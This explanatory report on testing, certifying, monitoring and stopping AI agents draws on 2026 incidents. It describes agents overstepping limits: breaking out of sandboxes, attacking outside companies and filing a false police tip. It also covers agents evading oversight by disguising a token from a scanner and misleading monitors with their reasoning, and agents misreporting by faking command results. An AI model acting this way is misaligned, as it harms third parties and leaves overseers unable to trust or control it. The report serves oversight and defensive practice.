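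Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that behaviour this bad was possible. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. When a safety score is noisy and the gain in usefulness is obvious, people tend to choose usefulness, so the firm should set its minimum safety score before anyone tries the new version.

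### Rules for outside testers

On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic admitted that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and the new practices add more layers.

The sandbox should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model. Testers should check this before every evaluation. They also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. The heat-pump firm can run a simpler check, using a script that tries to open a few outside websites and confirms that every attempt fails.

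**The firm should confirm that the task can be solved.** An agent given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it, and a dead link or a switched-off target can be enough to cause this. But the live web also has many tasks that nobody can complete, such as buying a dataset that the seller has withdrawn, so the firm needs to see how its agent handles them. It should include some deliberately impossible tasks, but only inside a sealed simulation, and it should count stopping as success. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its own tests.

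Testers should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false and the agent reaches a website, it has a reason to conclude that the website is fake. The instruction applies whether or not the agent has access. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions.

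However, a model can still ignore an instruction, and the instruction's effect can weaken as the model works. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the listed targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of the model's own work.

**Real-time monitoring.** A monitor that has the list of permitted targets and actions should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. But the model's reasoning can mislead the monitor too. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's claims of being in a simulation, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, compared with about 50% when it couldn't.

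Anthropic allows live internet access in these tests only case by case, after working out with the tester whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes out of bounds. The practices don't apply to customers who use its models with the normal safeguards, so the heat-pump firm doesn't have to follow them, but all four are easy enough to adopt anyway.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI focused more on its own training and research systems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training while staff strengthened the sandboxes. The new design assumes that one barrier will fail, so breaking into a single service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6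 Sol use tools.

Anthropic's internal monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs and ends the task, whereas OpenAI relies on staff to stop the agent. OpenAI aims to alert them within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. For the most serious alerts, they should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would have been much better than what happened in June, when staff saw a warning and let the test go on. But an agent can do a lot in an hour. If Hugging Face's 17,000 events were spread over a 48-hour weekend, about 350 happened each hour. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

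OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running a model. At that rate, the heat-pump firm would pay about $10 to monitor $50 of model use.

Anthropic and OpenAI take complementary approaches to impossible tasks. Anthropic asks testers to remove them by accident-proofing the test, while OpenAI is training its models to recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help. An agent on the live web will need to do the same, because nobody checks beforehand that its task is possible.

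### How many test runs are enough

Six affected runs in 141,006 is a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Suppose that every run has the same chance p of failing, whatever happens in the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent fails in about 43 of every million runs, a tester who runs it 10,000 times has about a 35% chance of seeing at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 70,000 runs. At $2 of computing per run, that would cost $140,000, which is probably more than a small firm would spend on testing a market-research agent. Yet a service that ran a million tasks a day would have about 43 failures a day.

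The formula assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not. Four of the six failures came from one exercise and hit the same company because of the same unlucky name. All six depended on a misconfiguration at one supplier. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a separate failure.

| What counts as one failure | Rate | Chance of seeing one in 10,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
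|---|---|---|---|
| Each affected run | 1 in 23,500 | 35% | 70,000 |
| Each organisation attacked | 1 in 47,000 | 19% | 141,000 |
| The shared misconfiguration | 1 in 141,000 | 7% | 422,000 |

All of these rows are slightly off because the failures were clustered. Running a correctly sealed exercise a million times would never have revealed the open connection, while the failure rate in exercises that had one was probably much higher than 1 in 23,500. Testers therefore learn more from varying the conditions than from repeating the same run.

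An agent's failure rate depends on the model, its setting, its tools and its instructions, so a rate measured under one set of conditions can't simply be applied to another. In AISI's figures, 10 of 122 runs were affected, or about 1 in 12. At that rate, 35 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For Mythos 5 alone, nine of 43 runs were affected.

We can't update the rate by adding the fourth incident either, because that run was outside the original 141,006. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts, and seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. That isn't a useful failure rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts had shown enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, but the result is reassuring about how much Anthropic had missed.

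If the heat-pump firm completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, an agent that writes one report a week would still have about a 41% chance of at least one failure in a year. A few hundred tests can rule out common failures, but the firm depends on its hard limits and approval gate for rare ones.

### Tests and ordinary use

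These incidents are weak evidence of how often a market-research agent would break into something. The models ran without the safeguards that customers get and had instructions to attack. Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. When OpenAI repeated its test with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users have, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

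These habits also appear outside cybersecurity. Anthropic built simulated programming and data tasks that an agent could finish only by testing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross that boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. A heat-pump agent that reaches a paywall is in a similar position on a much smaller scale. It may report that the data is unavailable, or it may try a password it found in a document.

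### Closed tests against live ones

The main objection to testing only in closed environments is that they leave out much of what makes the internet dangerous. A simulated web contains only the traps that somebody thought of. Its pages don't change overnight, and no stranger is inventing a new trick to use on the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that simulators are indispensable, but that the final evidence has to come from the environment where the agent will work.

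Simulations can also distort behaviour. In Anthropic's replica of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, against 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all of those runs, the model had reasoned that at least part of the scene was fake. It was right, so the test may exaggerate the danger. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual, which would make the test understate the danger. The timing also supports the objection, since Anthropic built its replica only after the original incidents had harmed real companies.

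Testing on the live internet can also affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to manipulate and the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered. Live access also didn't settle the question that simulations leave open. AISI still could not say when its agents understood that their targets were real, because the agents were on the real internet but had instructions to take part in an exercise.

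The objection therefore justifies having live stages, but not starting with them or giving a test agent more power than the test requires. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, but it could have supplied a fixed set or allowed downloads from a short list of sites. It now requires a justification for any internet access. After pausing its riskiest tests and adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, it resumed most of its work by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Closed or tightly controlled testing evidently doesn't have to halt the work.

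A tester can also ask the owners of live sites to take part. The heat-pump firm could ask one of its three data sellers for a test account, and have the agent publish to a password-protected copy of the blog. The agent would then use a real checkout and real web pages, and the seller would know whom to call if the agent behaved strangely.

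## Verification by independent parties

The heat-pump firm can now tell a data seller that its agent completed 300 test runs without a serious failure. But the firm chose the tests, ran them and wrote up the results itself, so the seller has to trust the firm's account. The credentials described under "Identifying the agent and the person behind it" let a seller check an agent's identity. Outsiders can also check five things about how the agent behaves and how its operator controls it.

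| What the outsider checks | Access needed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent behaves before release | A working copy with its real prompts and tools | The developer, or the public if a government institute does the testing |
| Which safeguards the operator has | Code, settings and logs | The operator, or researchers if the code is public |
| Whether the agent meets a standard | The company's policies and records, plus the running agent | The company that wants the certificate |
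| Whether a declared guardrail ran on one response | A signed record from secure hardware, and the guardrail's public code | The developer, who rents the hardware |
| What happened in an incident | Transcripts and staff, or only the traces left in public | The reviewer's funders, sometimes with free computing from the company |

A good result in one row doesn't imply a good result in the others. For example, an agent that passed every test in March may be running without its guardrail in June.

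### Testing behaviour before release

An outside tester needs access to the whole agent. If a heat-pump firm sent only the name of the model its agent runs on, the tester would be examining a different system, without the firm's instructions, payment tool or blog login.

The tester also has to be good at containment, which independence doesn't guarantee. The faulty environment in Anthropic's July cases belonged to Irregular, an outside testing firm, and UK AISI let agents reach real people and organisations in its own tests. A firm that hires a tester should therefore agree with it in writing on who checks the network before each run.

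### Autonomy certificates

The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which cap an agent's level of autonomy, would each apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. The certifier could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a company, and the proposal leaves open who would pay. It would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the certifier a private working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent acts at the claimed level and no higher.
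2. The certifier runs its own tests, which the developer doesn't see, to find out whether the argument holds.
3. If it does, the certifier issues the certificate, and the developer stores it with the agent's other details so that other developers and agents can read it. If it doesn't, the developer revises the agent or the argument and tries again.
4. When the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate lapses and the process starts over, though a minor change may go through faster.

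Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without human help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5, where the user only observes. Otherwise, a person may approve or reject its actions in the next round, give advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent passes. The heat-pump agent can't publish without approval, so it would fail alone and pass with an approver, which puts it at level 4.

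However, a weak agent would also fail when working alone, because it got stuck. The test would then give it a low level for lack of skill, and a better model could quickly raise that level without any change in the design. Testers should record whether the agent stopped because it had to wait for a person or because it didn't know what to do.

The certified level also doesn't reflect how carefully people supervise the agent. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that only needs its user to click "approve" first, and consider the risks similar. If the user approves everything, a level 4 certificate provides little assurance.

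### Reading safeguards from the code

An outsider can partly assess an operator's safeguards without running the agent. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates a released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as whether runs have a limit, whether consequential actions need permission and whether the agent protects secrets. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence, which ranges from documentation to independent testing. Fixed rules turn the ratings into a level from zero to seven stripes. An agent cannot receive more than two stripes unless actual runs have demonstrated the safety behaviours.

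In October 2026 the team applied the scheme to 30 public agent projects written in Python, using only their code and documentation. Seventeen projects got one stripe and one got two. For the other 12, the language models that acted as judges couldn't settle on a level because they hadn't seen the necessary files. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When they received a different selection of evidence, only 11 of 22 results stayed the same.

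The rules excluded a third stripe from the start, so these figures don't show that the 30 agents were bad. Naik and colleagues also revised the rules after seeing early results and have not yet validated the levels. The study is more useful as a measure of how much an outsider can learn by reading. A reviewer can find a spending cap in the heat-pump agent's code, but needs logs or a live test to find out whether the cap stops a payment.

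### AIUC-1, a certificate that companies can buy

In 2025, the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the perspective of Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. The company seeking the certificate first decides which agent to submit. AIUC then looks for gaps in its controls and helps close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent with prompt injections and attempts to extract data or trigger unsafe tool calls. Finally, the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Most companies need four to eight weeks.

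According to Sensiba, another audit firm, the auditor's access includes production code, configuration and logs. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) puts the number of attack scenarios at more than 5,000, though many are variations on the same attack. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits when companies take such tests seriously. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent must pass new technical tests every quarter to keep it. According to Mindgard, AIUC has not published what happens when an agent fails one.

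AIUC-1 certification is gaining acceptance, particularly in accounting. In November 2026 the financial software company BlackLine announced that it had earned the certificate (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). A month earlier the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, had joined AIUC in offering a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). AIUC-1 has no list price, but Mindgard considers it realistic mainly for large companies. The heat-pump firm is more likely to rent an agent from a certified supplier than to seek certification itself.

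The scheme has several conflicts of interest, which the security executive Lenny Zeltser describes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. It also helps applicants prepare for the tests, so it is partly checking its own advice. Applicants choose their own auditors, and audit firms want repeat business. Applicants also decide what counts as the agent, because the standard doesn't define the term. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies, whose dependence on fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

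AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would hurt their own insurance business. This incentive is real but limited. Mindgard reports that a licensed insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission that may shrink when losses are high. Insurance losses also include only harms that lead to a claim, and an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh might never lead to one.

Buyers can still get useful information from the certificate if they ask about the audit behind it. Zeltser recommends asking which model version, tools and data the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly test results. He also advises looking closely at the controls on safety and harm to society, because documents alone can satisfy some of them. The version of the standard also matters, because AIUC updates it every quarter. For example, a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists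 the image-generation company Recraft as certified under version 1.0 in January 2026.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Suppose the heat-pump firm announces that a public fact-checking program reviews each report before it goes out. A reader can't tell whether the program ran on the report in front of them, and the firm doesn't want to reveal its agent's prompts to prove it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to prove it with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer where the machine's user can't alter running code unnoticed. Phones use similar hardware to protect fingerprint data.

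1. The firm puts the fact-checker inside a wrapper, a program with public code that all of the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through.
2. The secure hardware loads the wrapper and computes a hash of its code, called the measurement (m).
3. The firm loads its private agent into the wrapper. The measurement doesn't include the agent, so the prompts stay secret.
4. The agent receives a request (x) and drafts a report. The fact-checker reviews the draft, and the wrapper releases the final version (r).
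5. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), which ties the proof to this request and this report. If the firm wants to keep the request private, it can hash the report alone.
6. The hardware signs a document containing m and d, using a key that the firm can't access.
7. The reader checks the signature against the hardware provider's public certificate, then computes both hashes independently. If m matches the public code and d matches the report, the declared fact-checker ran and nobody changed the report afterwards.

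Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. To test it, they altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and the final check caught every change. The agent and its guardrails took 25% to 38% longer to run than on an ordinary server. Producing the signed document took about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $138 for a 30-day month, compared with $0.0104 an hour, or about $7.50 a month, for the ordinary server.

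The design removes the need for an auditor, but the reader still has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. The wrapper in these trials also called outside companies' language models, so the reader has to decide whether to trust those companies too.

A guardrail can run exactly as promised and still be weak. In the trials, the fact-checker caught 81% of false claims, so a report with ten false claims would get a valid proof that the check ran even though about two went unnoticed. The other guardrail, which looked for unsafe content, caught only 54% of it. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest firm can also study it and reword a false claim until it passes. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against claiming that the proof establishes safety, and recommend that users accept it only for guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly.

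If a private agent that writes code can run commands inside the secure area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail there. Jin and colleagues suggest loading only text, such as prompts, after the hardware has taken its measurement. Under that restriction, the heat-pump firm would probably have to run its chart-drawing scripts somewhere else. The proof also covers only a single response, so the firm could publish one report with a proof and another without any check.

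### An incident review from the inside

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two of the three reviewers worked for METR. The third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which the reviewers needed to review about 1,300 very long transcripts.

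OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which continued after July 13. The reviewers could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

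OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. In return, METR could publish these terms and state at the start of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that were not noted in the text.

The reviewers acknowledge limits to METR's independence. METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and the reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers. This affected some of the reviewers' decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

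The reviewers tested the evidence they received. On the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers' drafts described the gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The reviewers randomly picked 100 messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. Because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, the test couldn't reveal something missing from both, but it would have exposed a badly skewed selection.

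GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the transcript reading, although copies of the same model had joined in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, since agents had faked the results of some commands in at least 7% of them.

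### Oversight from public traces

Transluce investigates agents without asking the companies that run them. Its report *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on evidence from a security service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes records of many of the scans. Agents had used the service to get around restrictions on their internet access. The investigators found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The evidence is fairly strong for activity from March 2026 onwards and weaker for activity in November 2025.

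In three cases, agents looking for ordinary data tried to hack the site that held it. The targets were the statistics site Data USA, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues linked the Data USA and Australian cases to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. The researchers released their data so that anyone could check the work, and no company had a right to edit the findings.

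This method leaves large gaps. The investigators couldn't see private scans or the agents' instructions. They found no sign that the three attacks had succeeded, but couldn't rule out that they had. One case on Transluce's list, from October, involved a program built to analyse a jazz recording and split across 42 web addresses. The volunteer who found it couldn't identify the model or its operator.

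Outside investigators can have commercial interests too. Two of the nine people who wrote the September investigation work for AIUC, which earns more if companies worry about their agents. The investigation lists their employer, and the public data makes it harder to exaggerate the findings.

The METR reviewers could read the agents' reasoning, but their agreement excluded whether the Hugging Face attack belonged to a wider pattern. Transluce had no access to the reasoning, but was free to look for that pattern and found similar behaviour from months earlier.

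### How much checking the public can see

The public can see very little about most agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues chose them from 95 candidates. Each agent had to act with little supervision, handle general tasks, require no programming skills, and have either many users or a major developer. Seven experts then searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent.

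The AI Agent Index lists no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Across all safety questions, 135 of 240 answers were missing. The Index's *Further Details* page adds that developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, many developers concentrate on the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it.

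A missing answer doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% had replied by publication, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The Index is also nearly a year old, so it doesn't include anything developers disclosed after the incidents of 2026.

The companies' broader safety plans were also thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company could have reached 54% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may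 do more or less than it has promised.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will also set up internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to apply.

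An auditor with enough access could check whether a company follows its own rules. For example, they could examine a sample of alerts like the one OpenAI's staff received in June and see how often staff stopped the work. The usefulness of such an audit depends largely on whether the auditor can choose the sample and publish the findings, as METR's experience shows.

Even a thorough audit of OpenAI would reveal almost nothing about the heat-pump agent. The firm rents OpenAI's model, but it wrote the instructions, connected the payment card and decided which actions need approval, none of which an auditor at OpenAI would see. The audit might also be out of date once the firm switches models or adds a tool.

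ISO 42001, an international standard, certifies how a company manages AI, whereas AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent. Zeltser advises buyers to check for both, because neither can replace the other.

Audits also cover only companies that agree to them. The agent MJ Rathbun could still have published its attack on Shambaugh even if every company whose models it used had passed an audit.

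## Monitoring, stopping and recovering a released agent

Even an agent that has passed every test and audit will sometimes do something its operator didn't plan for. Suppose the heat-pump agent finds that many installers show prices only to visitors who fill in a quote form. It starts submitting these forms in the names of invented homeowners, about 40 an hour. The forms are free and need no login, and the firm's approval gate covers only purchases and the blog, so no guardrail stops the agent.

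### Six steps after a mistake

To deal with the false quote requests, the firm has to complete six steps:

1. Record what the agent does. Software outside the agent should save every request, in a place the agent can't edit. An agent's own account isn't enough, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had faked the results of their commands.
2. Notice the problem, which requires a program or a person to read the record.
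3. Decide whether it is real and serious enough to interrupt the work.
4. Stop the agent, along with anything it has started elsewhere.
5. Undo what it did, here by withdrawing the requests.
6. Notify the installers, who may be preparing quotes for people who don't exist.

Each step depends on the ones before it, and the delays add up. If an agent causes harm at a steady rate r, the number of harmful actions is

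N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where t₁ is the time it takes to notice, t₂ the time to decide and t₃ the time to stop. If the firm notices after 10 minutes, decides in 30 and stops the agent in 5, the agent sends 30 false requests. If the problem starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, it sends more than 2,500. The last two steps determine how long each request goes on causing trouble. An installer who learns the truth within an hour has wasted a phone call, while one who learns a month later may have turned away a real customer.

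The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. If responders had taken the full hour that OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts, they would have been too late for nearly all of those systems.

### Single actions and whole trajectories

An approval gate checks one action at a time, which works well when an action is dangerous by itself, such as deleting a database. It works badly for the quote forms because a single request for a quote is ordinary, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone reads 40 requests and finds 40 different names.

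OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more deliberate case. A model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to recover these private solutions from the grading system. A scanner blocked the model's first attempt, which contained a login token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and told its user why. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result.

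A trajectory monitor compares the agent's sequence of actions with what the user asked for. It catches problems later than a check on each action does, because a pattern takes several steps to appear, and the first few may already have done harm. The heat-pump firm therefore needs both checks, one to block dangerous actions before they run and one to catch actions that look harmless individually but are harmful together.

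Monitors also produce false alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and one of them goes badly wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will produce about 11 alarms a day, and only about one in 12 will be real. Staff who mostly see false alarms may stop reading them carefully, as people do with approval requests. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which makes the alarms easier to take seriously but could let more real problems through.

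### OpenAI's long-running model

The model that disguised the token was a general-purpose system built to work unattended for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had given a limited group inside the company access to it and monitored its use.

Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the edge of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on tells entrants to post theirs on GitHub. Nobody had planted the benchmark's instructions to trick the model. It followed them, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results publicly.

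OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and trained this model to retain them better. A new monitor reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily. OpenAI then restored limited access.

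Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose the cases, graded the misses and published no figures. It had also designed the safeguards after studying similar failures, so the replay can't show how well they would catch new kinds of failure. And because a model may act differently each time, some of the original misbehaviour may not have recurred.

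The grading is debatable too. In one of the misses, the model explored other machines running under its user's name, for no good reason, and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, but the command timed out and did no damage. A firm that grades its own incidents should consider what would have happened if the action had worked, because a similar action might work next time.

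In a more convincing test, someone other than the monitor's builders would choose some of the cases and hide them from the builders. The tester would then replay each case many times, with and without the monitor, and publish both counts.

OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. That is better evidence than the replay, though it covers only what OpenAI could detect. The design also relies on the user to decide well when the monitor pauses a session, and a user waiting for a result has a reason to press "continue". A monitor also protects only the sessions it is connected to. When OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, its agents had just broken into Hugging Face from tests that had no such monitoring.

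### Anthropic's October review

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts the unintended actions it found into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid a limit in the model's own tool for fetching pages

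Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the actions much less serious than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests and said they had minimal real-world impact. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's long-running model did.

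The false homicide tip had a different cause. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. It submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

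The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that they didn't rule out submitting forms. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reported that, in other cases, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. Officials processed none of them.

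According to a police department statement reported by ABC News and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police said that Anthropic alerted them on October 7, but Anthropic gave the date as October 8, when the two sides met. The police called the delay unacceptable. Investigators had never seen the tip because the department's own system, rather than a safeguard at Anthropic, had flagged it as spam.

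Other incidents also took a long time to come to light.

| Incident | Time until somebody noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's agents act against real people and organisations | Up to 3 days | Security staff saw unusual data transfers |
| Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip | 72 days | Anthropic reviewed its records |
| The earliest of the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July | About 3 months | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search |
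| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | About 7 months | Staff were collecting records for METR |

PBS reported the April date used for the third row. In the last three cases, Anthropic had transcripts of what its models had done, but nobody had read the relevant ones. Reading every transcript is impractical, so in its wider search Anthropic had Claude read only those that showed signs of internet access. The heat-pump firm could similarly review a daily list of the forms its agent had submitted, and would find the invented homeowners by the next morning.

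Catching the action before it runs is better still. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three break-ins it disclosed in July, the live monitors that can block an action caught the behaviour reliably. The reviewer behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Newer monitors that read transcripts afterwards caught two, but the model's reasoning misled them in the Mythos 5 case.

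After finding the false tip, Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced it and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. By then it had built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in the review. But Anthropic had chosen those cases too and already knew what to look for, so it was sensible not to restore access on that evidence alone. The heat-pump firm can't take its agent offline and still get a market report, but it can return the agent to a short list of approved sites while it investigates.

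### Ways to stop an agent

Once the firm has decided to stop its agent, it can choose between several methods. Each depends on somebody's cooperation or control.

| Method | What it depends on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to stop | The model reads the message and obeys | Everything, if it doesn't |
| Ending the process | The firm controls every machine the agent runs on | Rented servers, scheduled jobs, agents at other companies |
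| Revoking credentials | Websites check for cancelled tokens and keys | Anything that needs no login |
| Freezing funds | A bank or wallet service can refuse payments | Free actions and prepaid computing |
| Letting authority expire | Websites and hosts enforce the deadline | All authorised activity until then |

One method is rarely enough to stop an agent, as the example of the quote forms shows. Freezing the card would not stop the submissions, because the forms are free, and neither would revoking the agent's credentials. A message telling the agent to stop might work, but the model receives new text only when the software next queries it. If the agent has written a script that works through a list of installers, the script may send hundreds of requests before then.

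The firm should therefore block the agent's outgoing traffic first, which takes effect within seconds and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. It can then revoke the credentials, freeze the card and end the process. Before deleting anything, it should copy the agent's files and check the record for servers, scheduled jobs and child tasks that might still be running. The firm should practise and time these steps before release, because the time they take is t₃ in the formula above.

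All of these steps require somebody to act. Expiring authority is the best protection against an operator who falls ill, goes on holiday or loses interest, because the agent stops unless somebody renews its permission. If each permission lasts for a period T and the operator disappears at a random moment, the agent keeps its permission for another T/2 on average and T at most. A daily permission would last another 12 hours on average.

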